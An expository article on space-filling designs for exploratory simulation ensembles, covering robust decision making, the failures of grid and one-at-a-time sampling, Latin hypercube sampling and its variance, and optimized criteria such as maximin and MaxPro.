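# Space-filling experimental designs for exploratory modeling ensembles

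## What exploratory ensembles are for and why their inputs need a design

An exploratory ensemble is a large set of simulation runs in which the uncertain inputs vary across the full range the analyst considers possible. Analysts use it to learn which assumptions produce which outcomes. Steven Bankes and others at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed the approach in the early 1990s, partly in studies for the US Army. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience among the fields where the institute now uses a method built on this approach.

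An analyst cannot run a model at every combination of its inputs, so they must choose a finite list of input points, which statisticians call the design. What the analyst can learn from the ensemble depends on where those points lie.

### Models that predict and models that explore

*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) distinguishes two uses of models that people often confuse. A consolidative model combines what is known about a system, and its users treat the output as a prediction. In exploratory modeling, the analyst runs a model under many combinations of assumptions to see what follows from each, without claiming that any one combination is the best prediction. The same code can serve both uses, but a run supports different conclusions in each.

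Bankes had set out the reasoning a year earlier in a RAND note, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992). He distinguished models by whether experiments can test them. Digital wind tunnels and codes that simulate nuclear explosions work very well, even though they are huge programs and some were written with primitive tools, because engineers can check their outputs against measurements. Analysts can't test a combat model this way because they can't repeat a world war. Partial checks, such as reproducing past data, reduce the uncertainty in such a model, but not enough for detailed prediction. Adding detail makes the model look more realistic without making it more valid. A run of an unvalidated model is therefore a computational experiment that yields information about the model, and the analyst has to argue separately that the finding also holds for the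 world.

Circumstances that call for exploration are usually described as deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or the value of its outcomes. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) use the Channel Tunnel to show what can happen when uncertainty is ignored. Most passenger forecasts left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price response of the ferry operators, and twenty years after its opening in 1994 the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast. But an exploratory study would have caught the problem only if someone had thought to include airline competition as an input.

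Bankes argued that a model that cannot predict can still be useful, because partial information can give partial answers, and that the analyst should look for conclusions that hold across all the plausible models. A single run can also be useful as an existence proof. Pruyt, Auping and colleagues argue in *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong* that once a run shows that a system can behave in some unexpected way under plausible assumptions, the debate about policy may change. General claims, such as "this policy does better everywhere", need more evidence. They are only as strong as the search for exceptions, and a search that leaves large parts of the input space unsampled is weak.

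### One study from start to finish

Robust decision making (RDM) is the best-known framework built on exploratory ensembles. Analysts use it to look for strategies that perform well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures. An RDM study starts from the options, whereas conventional decision analysis requires the parties to agree on assumptions before the options are ranked. The analysts run each option through many futures, look for the conditions under which it does badly, weigh the trade-offs, and use the results to propose better options, which they test in the same way.

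RDM analysts frame a study by sorting its contents into four categories, abbreviated XLRM. X stands for the uncertainties outside the decision maker's control, L for the policy levers, R for the relations inside the system, and M for the measures of outcome. Kwakkel (2017), in *The Exploratory Modeling Workbench*, writes the scheme as M = f(X, L), where f is the simulation model. If experts disagree about the relations, the analyst can add to X a switch that selects which version of the disputed equation the model uses, and vary it like any other input.

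An early RDM study, which Robert Lempert of RAND describes in the book by Marchau and colleagues, shows the steps in order. It examined whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as tax carbon.

| | Meaning | In the climate study |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties | Thirty inputs, among them the future cost of each energy technology, how fast users learn about new technology from one another, and the damage from climate change |
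| L | Levers | A carbon tax and a technology subsidy, giving four strategies: neither, tax only, subsidy only, both |
| R | Relations | A simulation of many separate energy users choosing between technologies, linked to a simple model of economic growth |
| M | Measures | The present value of world economic output, and greenhouse gas emissions in the middle of the 21st century |

The researchers then took a plausible range for each input from the microeconomics literature and restricted which combinations of inputs were allowed. With each combination, the model had to reproduce about fifty years of economic growth and energy market shares, and new technologies could spread no faster than the fastest rate on record.

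A genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selecting and recombining them, then searched for the most diverse set of inputs that met all the conditions. It produced 1,611 futures that all fitted the history from 1950 to 2000. Their mid-century emissions still differed by up to a factor of ten, so matching past data did little to narrow the range of future emissions. The researchers ran all four strategies in every future, giving 6,444 pairs of strategy and future (own arithmetic).

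They judged each result by its regret, the gap between a strategy and the best available strategy in the same future. If u(i, j) is the economic output that strategy i yields in future j, then

regret(i, j) = max over k of u(k, j) − u(i, j),

and the best strategy in each future has a regret of zero there. Regret keeps the comparison fair in futures where every strategy does badly.

Many later studies instead simply label each run a success or a failure. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*, describes a 2019 study by Lamontagne and colleagues with 5.2 million runs of a combined climate and economic model. A run counted as intolerable if warming passed 2 °C in 2100, if cutting emissions cost more than 3% of gross world product, or if climate damage exceeded 2% of it. Such thresholds are choices, and an exercise on Dutch dikes in Doss-Gollin's course shows students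 that a different definition of failure can change which inputs matter.

The last step is to search for patterns. In the climate study, the two strategies that included a tax consistently did better than the other two, so the researchers dropped those two. They then picked out the five inputs most strongly correlated with emissions. Four of these governed coordination failures, in which a promising technology spreads slowly because its costs fall only with wide adoption and cautious users lack experience of it. The fifth was the damage from climate change. The researchers plotted regret against each pair of these inputs, and the ten plots showed much the same pattern. The combination of tax and subsidy had lower and less variable regret, except where coordination failures were weak, climate damage was small, or both. Researchers now do much of this search with algorithms such as PRIM, which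 looks for simple boxes of input values where the runs of interest are concentrated.

The researchers had examined only a few of the thirty dimensions in this way, so they used a genetic algorithm to search the others for futures that contradicted their conclusion. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found no plausible ones. This is good evidence but not proof, because an optimiser can miss a counterexample that exists.

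### The input space as a cube

A run with eight uncertain inputs is a point in an eight-dimensional space, with one axis for each input. The input space is the set of all combinations within the stated ranges. Its axes carry different units (dollars, years, percentages), so analysts usually rescale every input to run from 0 to 1. An input x with lower limit a and upper limit b becomes

u = (x − a) / (b − a).

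The input space is then the unit cube, so the same design can serve models of a dike, an epidemic or an economy. The distance between two points also no longer depends on the inputs' units, such as whether a cost is in dollars or millions of dollars.

A model's default settings can lie far from the middle of their possible ranges. In the lake problem, a standard test case that Kwakkel uses, a town decides how much phosphorus to release into a lake that can tip into a lasting polluted state. One of the five uncertain inputs is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.45 and has a default of 0.42. On the rescaled axis, that default sits at (0.42 − 0.1) / 0.35, or about 0.91. Another input, which shapes how phosphorus re-enters the water from the sediment, ranges from 2 to 4.5 and has a default of 2, so its default sits at 0, on the edge of the cube (own arithmetic).

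### Why a grid fails

The obvious way to cover a cube is to run every combination of a few levels of each input, in a grid. With two inputs and ten levels each, this takes 100 runs. With eight inputs it takes 10⁸, or 100 million. At one second per run, that is more than three years of computing, and a ninth input would make it more than thirty. Fast models and parallel machines allow only a few more inputs. The Lamontagne study used 5.2 million runs, but a grid over its 24 uncertain parameters would need 16.8 million with only two levels for each (own arithmetic).

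Coarser grids are feasible to run but provide little information. Two levels for each of eight inputs require 256 runs, all at the corners of the cube if the levels are the ends of the ranges. Bankes noted that testing the extremes is enough for a well-behaved model, where a range of inputs maps to a range of outputs. In a nonlinear model, a continuous range of one input can map to several disconnected ranges of output, and the jumps between them may occur anywhere inside the cube.

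Grids have a second weakness, which more computing does not fix. Suppose that only two of the eight inputs affect the outcome, and the analyst cannot know beforehand which two. The 100 million runs then contain just 100 different combinations of the inputs that matter, each repeated a million times. The analyst still sees only ten values of each input.

### Why changing one input at a time fails

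The other obvious design needs far fewer runs. The analyst starts with a best estimate for every input, moves one input up and then down, and returns it to its estimate before moving the next. With ten inputs, this takes 21 runs, and any change in the output has a single known cause. This one-at-a-time method is very common in sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the output. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a summary by the statistician Andrea Saltelli, reported that 96% of sensitivity analyses published in 2014 used it. A later review, *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019), found that 42% of the highly cited papers it examined failed to explore the input space properly.

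Its first fault is that it cannot detect interactions, cases in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Take a model with two inputs and the output

y = (u₁ − ½)(u₂ − ½).

An analyst who starts from the centre and moves either input alone gets y = 0 every time and concludes that neither input matters, even though the output is +¼ or −¼ at the corners of the square. UABDivulga gives the example of a chemical reaction that may turn explosive only for a particular combination of inputs, which the one-at-a-time procedure will never find.

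The second fault concerns distance. Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric proof of the method's inefficiency. Place the best estimate at the centre of the unit cube. Every other point in the design differs from the centre in one coordinate only, by at most ½, so it lies no more than ½ from the centre. All the points therefore fall within the ball of radius ½ that just touches the faces of the cube. In d dimensions this ball has the volume

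V(d) = π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(d/2 + 1) is simply the factorial of d/2 when d is even. The cube has volume 1, so V(d) is also the ball's share of it. In two dimensions the ball takes up 78.5% of the cube and in three dimensions 52.4%. In eight dimensions its share has dropped to 1.6%. For ten the formula gives π⁵ / (1,024 × 120), about 0.0025, which is the source of Saltelli's statement that the method leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored.

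The ball behind that figure measures how far the runs reach from the centre of the cube. No design literally "explores" a percentage of the cube, because any finite set of points has zero volume. A point drawn uniformly from the ten-dimensional cube typically lies about 0.9 from the centre (own arithmetic), whereas no one-at-a-time run lies more than 0.5 from it. The proof also assumes a central starting point, which the lake problem does not have. With an off-centre default, the points can leave the ball, but they still lie on a few lines that cross at the default, and the runs still do not show what happens when two inputs change together.

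If the output is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, then varying the inputs one at a time fully shows how the output depends on them. But the analyst would have to know that the model has this form before exploring it.

### What space-filling asks for

UABDivulga describes the remedy as spreading the points as uniformly as possible through the space of all combinations. A design is space-filling if it leaves no large part of the input space empty by some stated measure, such as the distance from any location in the cube to the nearest design point, or the match between the share of points in a sub-box and the volume of that box. All the inputs vary at once, and the analyst chooses the number of runs directly, whereas in a grid that number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In *Exploratory Analysis*, Paul Davis of RAND recommended structured designs for military simulation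 because the number of dimensions can explode as analysts admit more uncertainties, and he named Latin hypercubes among the designs that reduce the number of runs. A Latin hypercube of 1,000 points gives each input 1,000 different values, one in each of 1,000 equal slices of its range, compared with ten values in the grid of 100 million runs.

With many inputs, leaving "no large part" of the space empty guarantees little. Cutting each of eight ranges in half gives 256 sub-boxes, and 1,000 well-spread points put about four in each. Cutting each range into thirds gives 6,561 sub-boxes, so at least 5,561 of them must stay empty (own arithmetic). A good design cannot make up for this shortage of points, but it can keep the gaps from being much larger than the number of runs makes necessary.

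Evenly spread inputs also do not guarantee varied outputs. A model may give nearly the same result over most of the cube and something quite different in one small region. Suppose runaway growth occurs only when three particular inputs all lie in the top tenth of their ranges. That region fills a thousandth of the cube, and 1,000 independent random points miss it about 37% of the time (own arithmetic). Pruyt and colleagues treat covering the input space and generating the greatest variety of outcomes as different purposes that call for different sampling techniques. Davis wanted exploratory analysis to examine much of the outcome space. An analyst with that aim can start from a space-filling design and use the first results to decide where to run the model next.

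## How Latin hypercube sampling works

Latin hypercube sampling (LHS) is one of the most widely used ways to choose the input points for a computer experiment. For a design of n runs, the analyst divides the range of each input into n equal slices and places n points so that each slice contains exactly one point. The name comes from the Latin square, a square grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and once in every column. In a two-input design, the points are arranged like the copies of one symbol in a Latin square.

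### Origins in reactor safety

The method came out of work on nuclear accidents. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study, which critics said did not adequately represent the uncertainty in its results. *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty* (Helton and Davis, 2002) reprints the statistician Ronald Iman's 1980 timeline of what followed. In the autumn of 1975, Michael McKay of the Los Alamos laboratory told the statistician William Conover about a reactor code with 200 inputs that took eight and a half hours per run. Changing one input at a time would have needed 401 runs, or about 142 days of computing (own arithmetic). Conover proposed the method in an unpublished manuscript, and its present name first appeared in a Los Alamos report a year later.

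The standard reference is McKay and Conover's 1979 article with Richard Beckman. Vilnis Eglājs had independently proposed an equivalent technique in 1977, in a Russian-language paper written with P. Audze and published in Riga. Lin and Tang (2014), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, cite that paper for a different contribution, a criterion for keeping a design's points apart.

Iman, a former student of Conover's, did much to spread the method. At Sandia National Laboratories, he used it to study reactor accidents and radioactive waste, and he wrote the first widely distributed program for it. He and Conover also found a way to impose chosen rank correlations on the inputs while still sampling each slice once.

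### Building a design by hand

Boschini and Gerosa (2026), in *Latin hypercube sampling to reduce the variance in Monte Carlo integration*, describe the version of the algorithm that the Python library SciPy uses. For n runs:

1. Cut each input's range, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, into n slices of width 1/n, numbered 0 to n − 1.
2. For each input separately, put the slice numbers into a random order. The i-th number in the list is the slice that run i will use.
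3. Draw a random position within each slice.
4. Convert the results to the units of the model.

If πⱼ(i) is the slice number of input j in run i, and Vᵢⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1, the coordinate is

uᵢⱼ = (πⱼ(i) + Vᵢⱼ) / n.

For example, a five-run design might vary two inputs of the lake problem, the phosphorus loss rate (0.1 to 0.45) and the sediment input (2 to 4.5). The shuffled slice numbers might be 2, 0, 4, 1, 3 for the loss rate and 3, 1, 2, 4, 0 for the sediment input. If the random positions within their slices are 0.30 and 0.80 in run 1, its coordinates are (2 + 0.30)/5 = 0.46 and (3 + 0.80)/5 = 0.76. The loss rate is then 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.46 = 0.261. The same calculation gives the values for the other runs (own arithmetic).

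| Run | Slices | Positions within slices | u₁ | u₂ | Loss rate | Sediment input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 0.30, 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.261 | 3.900 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0.60, 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.142 | 2.625 |
| 3 | 4, 2 | 0.10, 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.387 | 3.275 |
| 4 | 1, 4 | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.233 | 4.200 |
| 5 | 3, 0 | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.352 | 2.350 |

Some analysts put each point in the middle of its slice instead of at a random position. Lin and Tang call this design a lattice sample, after work by Patterson in 1954.

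The conversion in step 4 is linear when the analyst wants to cover every part of a range equally. For an input with a probability distribution, the analyst instead takes the value below which a share u of the distribution lies, so the slices have equal probability but different widths. Helton and Davis use an input with a triangular distribution from 0 to 10 that peaks at 8. With five runs, the lowest slice covers 0 to 4, while the slice just below the peak covers only about 6.9 to 8 (own arithmetic).

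### What the slices guarantee

Every input takes n different values spread over its whole range. This still holds if the analyst later ignores some of the inputs, because deleting a column from the table leaves a valid Latin hypercube in the remaining columns. *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 2000; reprint of the 1979 article) points out the advantage that when only a few inputs drive the output, each of them is fully covered, whichever they turn out to be.

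This guarantee does not extend to combinations of inputs. Two inputs with five slices each make 25 cells, and a five-run design fills five of them, determined by the random order in step 2. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) notes that the scheme superimposes well-stratified one-dimensional samples, which cannot be expected by itself to fill a space of many dimensions evenly.

### How much the method improves an average

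Most mathematical results about LHS concern the average of the model's output over the cube. In an exploratory ensemble, the share of runs in which a policy fails estimates such an average, with each failure counted as 1 and every other run as 0. The estimate is right on average over many random designs, because each point, considered alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the cube. Its variance measures how much it changes from one design to the next. With plain Monte Carlo sampling, which uses n independent random points, this variance is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the model's output.

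For the output f = x₁ + x₂, each input has a variance of 1/12, so σ² is 1/6 and the mean estimated from five random runs has a variance of 1/30. A Latin hypercube samples every slice of each input exactly once, so the estimate varies only with where each point sits inside its slices. A slice is a fifth as wide as the full range, so the variance of the estimate is n² = 25 times smaller, or 1/750 (own arithmetic). Conover's 1975 manuscript derives the same factor for any linear model with independent, uniformly distributed inputs. The design in the table gives an estimate of 1.008, against a true mean of 1.

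The result is very different for f = (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½), whose true mean is 0. This function is a pure interaction, meaning that averaging over either input removes the effect of the other. The five points in the table give an estimate of about −0.007. Pairing the same ten coordinates in increasing order, from the smallest u₁ with the smallest u₂ to the largest with the largest, raises the estimate to 0.069 but leaves the estimate for x₁ + x₂ at 1.008. The estimate for an interaction depends on how the slices are paired, and LHS pairs them at random.

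LHS in fact does slightly worse than random sampling here. With five runs the variance of the estimate is about 0.00171, against 1/720, or 0.00139, for independent points. That is 23% higher (own arithmetic). A formula in the article by McKay and colleagues explains both results. It can be written as

Var(LHS) = Var(random) + ((n − 1)/n) · C,

where C is the covariance between the outputs of two runs in the same design. Two runs can never share a slice. If one run has a low x₁, the other is likely to have a higher one, and for a sum the two errors tend to cancel, so C is negative (−0.04 in this example). For the product, suppose one run lies in the corner where both inputs are low and the output is positive. The other run is then pushed towards higher values of both inputs, where the output is positive too. The errors reinforce each other, and C is +0.0004 (own arithmetic).

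The statistician Michael Stein extended this to functions in general in 1987. He split the output into a constant, a separate effect for each input, and a remainder:

f(x) = μ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d) + r(x).

Here μ is the mean of f over the cube, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is the average of f over all the other inputs, with xⱼ held fixed, minus μ. The remainder r contains the interactions. If σⱼ² is the variance of fⱼ, then for large n

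Var(LHS) ≈ (σ² − σ₁² − … − σ_d²) / n.

The slices remove the variance due to single inputs and leave the variance due to interactions. This holds even when an input's own effect is a smooth curve or a single threshold, because the effect still changes little within most of the narrow slices.

Art Owen showed in 1997 that there is a limit to how much worse LHS can be than plain Monte Carlo. For any function with finite variance σ², the variance of the estimate from n LHS runs is at most σ²/(n − 1), which is the variance of plain Monte Carlo with one run fewer. Boschini and Gerosa summarise the bound as guaranteeing equal or lower variance, but the five-run interaction shows that this is only approximately true. The variance can be up to 25% higher than plain Monte Carlo's with five runs and about 1% higher with 100, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

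An earlier theorem by McKay and colleagues rules out any loss when the output is monotonic in every input, meaning that raising a given input always moves the output in the same direction, if it moves at all. Drew and Homem-de-Mello report that Hoshino and Takemura later extended the theorem to allow one non-monotonic input. The product above meets neither condition, because raising x₁ increases it when x₂ is above ½ and decreases it when x₂ is below ½.

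The size of the gain depends on the model. McKay and colleagues tested a code that simulates the loss of pressure in a ruptured water pipe over 20 milliseconds, using four inputs and 16 runs. They repeated the test 50 times with each sampling method. The standard deviation of the estimated mean pressure was roughly a quarter as large under LHS as under random sampling. Random sampling would have needed about 256 runs to match it (own arithmetic). They also tried halving each input's range and drawing one point from each of the 16 resulting boxes. This did better than random sampling but clearly worse than LHS.

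Boschini and Gerosa found much less benefit from LHS when estimating what fraction of merging black holes a gravitational-wave detector would pick up. With about a million simulated signals, LHS and a variant that also spreads pairs of inputs evenly reduced the variance only marginally, and the reduction had low statistical significance. They still consider the designs worth using, because constructing one takes almost no computation compared with running the simulations. Helton and Davis see little reason to use LHS when a model runs quickly, since the analyst can make more runs instead.

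The weakness with interactions is serious for exploratory work because the outcomes of interest often need several conditions at once. In the earlier example, runaway growth occurs only when three inputs all lie in the top tenth of their ranges. The effects of single inputs account for only 2.7% of the variance in whether it occurs. A Latin hypercube of 1,000 points misses that region about 36% of the time, hardly better than the 37% for independent random points (own arithmetic). If runaway growth depended on just one of these inputs being in its top tenth, exactly 100 of the 1,000 points would meet the condition in every Latin hypercube.

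An analyst who knows in advance which inputs interact can improve on Latin hypercube sampling. *The generalization of Latin hypercube sampling* (2015) describes partially stratified sampling, which groups such inputs and spreads the points evenly over each group. In an exploratory study, however, the analyst is often trying to discover those interactions.

### When the points line up

Suppose step 2 produces the same order for both inputs. The five runs then fall in slices (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). This is a valid Latin hypercube, with one point in every row and every column, but all five points lie along the diagonal of the square. No run combines a high value of one input with a low value of the other. An analyst also could not distinguish a model that depends only on x₁ from one that depends in the same way only on x₂, because their outputs would be nearly identical.

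With each run in the middle of its slices, two corners of the square are about 0.71 from the nearest run. In the table's design, every corner is within 0.53 of a run (own arithmetic).

With two inputs and five runs, there are 120 possible pairings, and two of them put every point on a rising or falling diagonal, a chance of 1 in 60. Eight inputs form 28 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair falls on a diagonal is about 39%. Exact diagonals are very rare in larger designs, but weaker correlations still occur. In a random design of 100 runs, the correlation between two columns typically differs from zero by about 0.1, and one or two of the 28 pairs are likely to exceed 0.2 in either direction (own arithmetic).

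The points in a Latin hypercube can easily cluster along a diagonal. In the five-run design that Lin and Tang print to illustrate the method, the levels of two of the three inputs have a correlation of −0.7 (own arithmetic), and most of the points run from one corner towards the opposite one. Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, note similar clustering in a seven-run design. The usual response is to generate many Latin hypercubes, or rearrange one, and keep a design whose points lie far apart or whose columns are nearly uncorrelated.

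### Adding runs to a finished design

Analysts often want more runs after the first batch. With independent random points they can draw more, but a Latin hypercube is built for a fixed n. Adding one run to the design in the table means cutting each range into six slices instead of five, and the old points may end up sharing slices. On the first input, 0.38 and 0.46 now share a slice, as do 0.72 and 0.82, which leaves three slices empty, and one new point can fill only one of them. On the second input, the five old points happen to fall in five different slices, so a sixth point can fill the remaining one.

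*LHS in LHS* (2025) proposes measuring this damage by the "LHS degree", the share of slices across all inputs that contain at least one point. A perfect Latin hypercube scores 1. The best possible six-run extension of the table scores 10/12, or about 0.83 (own arithmetic).

Doubling the number of runs avoids the problem. The analyst cuts every slice in half. Each old point occupies one half and leaves the other free, so each input has exactly n free halves. The analyst shuffles these separately for each input and draws a value from each half to form n new points, which together with the old ones make a Latin hypercube of 2n runs. In the table, the free tenths of the first input start at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and those of the second start at 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The two lists can be paired in any order.

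Cutting each slice into three works the same way and adds 2n runs. *Refined Stratified Sampling for efficient Monte Carlo based uncertainty quantification* (2015) calls such schemes hierarchical Latin hypercube sampling. Their drawback is that the design grows exponentially with the number of extensions. A study that starts with 1,000 runs and doubles the design three times needs 8,000 in total.

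In a nested design, the analyst starts by generating one large Latin hypercube in which a subset of the points is itself a smaller Latin hypercube, and runs that subset first. If the results are clear enough, the study can stop there with a balanced design. The analyst must choose the largest size in advance and can stop only at the sizes built into the design.

In a sliced design, the runs of a large Latin hypercube divide completely into batches, called slices, each of which is also a Latin hypercube. The batches can be run on different computers or with different versions of a model, and each still covers every input evenly. Doubling an existing design of n runs also produces a sliced design, because the n new points take the free half of each original interval in every input's range and so form a Latin hypercube themselves.

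A simpler option is to generate a second, independent Latin hypercube of the same size and pool the results. The combined set has two points in each original slice and may not divide the ranges any more finely, but the analyst can see how much the conclusions change from one design to the next. The analyst can't see this directly from a single Latin hypercube because its runs are not independent of one another. Helton and Davis describe the use of this approach in the 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US repository for radioactive waste. The analysts sampled 57 uncertain inputs with three separate Latin hypercubes of 100 runs each, compared the results, and then pooled all 300 runs.

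## Optimized Latin hypercubes

Randomly pairing the slices of a Latin hypercube sometimes produces clustered or diagonal designs. To avoid these, analysts can use an optimized Latin hypercube, which is chosen to score well on a numerical criterion. Optimization changes only how the slices are paired. The analyst has to choose the criterion, and a design that does well on one can do badly on another.

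### Distance between runs

In 1990 the statisticians Johnson, Moore and Ylvisaker proposed two criteria based on distance. A maximin design maximises the smallest distance between any two runs,

min over i ≠ j of d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where d is usually the ordinary Euclidean distance. No two runs then nearly repeat each other. As Lin and Tang point out, however, the criterion tends to push points towards the edges of the cube, and several points may share a value of an input. With four runs and two inputs, the maximin design is the four corners of the square, which tests only two values of each input. In 1995 Morris and Mitchell suggested looking for maximin designs only among Latin hypercubes, which rules out such repeats.

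A minimax design minimises the fill distance, which is the distance from the worst-covered location in the cube to its nearest run:

max over x of min over i of d(x, xᵢ).

The fill distance matters most to analysts who plan to fit a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation that predicts the output at inputs that were not run. A common surrogate is the Gaussian process, which treats the outputs at nearby inputs as correlated and predicts a new output mainly from nearby runs. Deng and colleagues review theorems in which the bound on the worst prediction error shrinks as the fill distance shrinks. If the fitted surrogate is smoother than the true function, the bound also grows with the ratio of the fill distance to the smallest distance between runs.

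Few analysts use minimax designs, because computing the fill distance requires searching the whole cube. *Numerical studies of space filling designs* (Damblin, Couplet and Iooss, 2013) reports that checking a fine grid of locations becomes impractical above three inputs, and that a faster geometric method becomes difficult beyond four or five. The maximin criterion requires only the n(n − 1)/2 distances between pairs of runs.

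The smallest distance is easy to compute but hard to optimize, because most changes to a design leave the closest pair where it was. Morris and Mitchell replaced it with a sum over all pairs:

φₚ = [Σ over i < j of d(xᵢ, xⱼ)^(−p)]^(1/p).

A lower φₚ indicates a design whose points are better spread out. Close pairs of points dominate the sum, increasingly so as p grows, and for very large p the design with the lowest φₚ is a maximin design. Typical values of p range from 5 for small designs to 50 for large ones. With p = 2, φₚ ranks designs in the same order as the criterion Audze and Eglājs published in 1977.

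Minimising φₚ instead of maximising the smallest distance directly loses little. With 100 runs and p = 50, the design with the lowest φₚ has a smallest distance at least 84% as large as the best possible (own calculation, from an inequality that Damblin and colleagues quote). Damblin and colleagues also ran 30 searches with each criterion for designs of 100 runs and ten inputs. The searches that minimised φₚ produced designs with their closest points farther apart than the searches that tried to maximise the smallest distance directly.

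### Uniformity and correlation

Discrepancy measures how far the share of points in sub-boxes departs from the volume of those boxes. Two versions that average the squared departures have formulas a computer can evaluate quickly. The centred L2 discrepancy uses boxes that stretch to the nearest corner of the cube:

C² = (13/12)^d − (2/n) Σᵢ Πₖ (1 + ½aᵢₖ − ½aᵢₖ²) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Πₖ (1 + ½aᵢₖ + ½aⱼₖ − ½|xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|),

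where aᵢₖ = |xᵢₖ − ½|, i and j run over the n points, and k runs over the d inputs. The wrap-around L2 discrepancy uses boxes that may leave the cube on one side and re-enter on the opposite side:

W² = −(4/3)^d + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Πₖ [3/2 − |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|(1 − |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|)].

Both versions also include boxes in every subset of the inputs, so a low value requires even coverage of pairs and triples of inputs as well as of the whole cube. Because they average over all boxes, one close pair of runs or one hole changes them little.

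Another approach minimizes the correlation between every pair of columns, so that an analyst can estimate the linear effect of one input without confusing it with that of another. Deng and colleagues describe Latin hypercubes in which all these correlations are exactly zero. Such designs exist for two or more inputs whenever the number of runs is at least four and not of the form 4m + 2, which rules out 10, 30 and 50 runs. The best constructions they list handle 12 inputs with 16 runs and 48 inputs with 64 runs.

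Zero correlation does not guarantee good coverage. For example, a five-run design that pairs slices 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 of input 1 with slices 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 of input 2 has a correlation of 0, but four of its five points lie on one diagonal line (own arithmetic).

### Projections onto a few inputs

Often only a few inputs matter, so a design should also cover pairs and triples of inputs evenly when the analyst drops the other columns.

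In 1993 Boxin Tang showed how to use an orthogonal array to build a Latin hypercube that also spreads its points evenly over combinations of inputs. In an orthogonal array of strength t, any t columns contain every combination of levels equally often. For example, an array of strength 2 can have nine runs and four inputs with three levels each. In each column, Tang's method replaces the three 1s with the slice numbers 1, 2 and 3 in random order, the three 2s with 4, 5 and 6, and the three 3s with 7, 8 and 9. The result is a Latin hypercube in which every pair of inputs has exactly one point in each cell of a 3 × 3 grid. A random nine-run Latin hypercube achieves this for a given pair only about 13% of the time (own arithmetic).

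Arrays of strength 3 extend the guarantee to triples of inputs. This covers the earlier example, in which runaway growth occurs only when three inputs all lie in the top tenth of their ranges. An array of strength 3 with eleven levels exists for eight inputs and 11³ = 1,331 runs. A Latin hypercube built on it always has one point where any three given inputs all lie in the top eleventh of their ranges, so it cannot miss the region. A set of 1,331 independent random points would miss it about 26% of the time (own arithmetic). However, these designs exist only for certain numbers of runs, and they leave the positions within each cell to chance.

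The maximum projection criterion, or MaxPro, which Joseph, Gul and Ba introduced in 2015, works for any number of runs. The analyst minimises

ψ = [(2/(n(n − 1))) Σ over i < j of 1 / Πₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²]^(1/d).

Euclidean distance adds the squared differences between two runs across the inputs, whereas MaxPro multiplies them and minimizes the sum of the reciprocals of these products over all pairs of runs. If two runs nearly coincide on even one input, their product is close to zero and its reciprocal is very large. Minimizing the sum therefore keeps runs apart in every subset of the inputs.

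MaxPro does not give every part of the cube an equal chance of receiving a point. Vořechovský and Mašek (2026), in *Uniform maximum projection designs for computer experiments*, generated 10,000 optimized designs for each of several sizes and counted where the points fell. The designs undersampled the corners, and some never placed a point in large parts of the cube. Averages computed from them were biased. When a test function depended on only some of the design's five inputs, MaxPro estimated its mean less accurately than randomly paired Latin hypercubes did.

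Joseph and colleagues knew that their points were unevenly spread but did not consider this a serious problem, because they wanted to approximate functions, not estimate averages. The bias matters more in an exploratory ensemble, where analysts often estimate the share of runs in which a policy fails and look for the extreme combinations of inputs in the corners. Vořechovský and Mašek removed the bias by replacing each difference |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ| with the smaller of itself and 1 minus itself, so that distances wrap around the cube. Earlier work summarised by He, Gong and Li (2025) in *Optimized and regularly repeated lattice-based Latin hypercube designs for large-scale computer experiments* found that designs optimized for ordinary maximin distance or centred discrepancy are also unevenly spread.

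### Three five-run designs compared

The table applies these criteria to three designs with two inputs (own arithmetic). Each heading lists, in order, the slices of input 2 that are paired with slices 1 to 5 of input 1. Each point lies in the middle of its slices, and distances are measured in slice widths for every criterion except the two discrepancies. Higher values are better for the smallest distance, and lower values are better in all other rows except the correlation and the number of closest pairs.

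| | Diagonal: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Tilted: 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 | Balanced: 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smallest distance | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | √5 ≈ 2.24 |
| Pairs at that distance | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Fill distance | 3.54 | 2.55 | 1.90 |
| φ₅ | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
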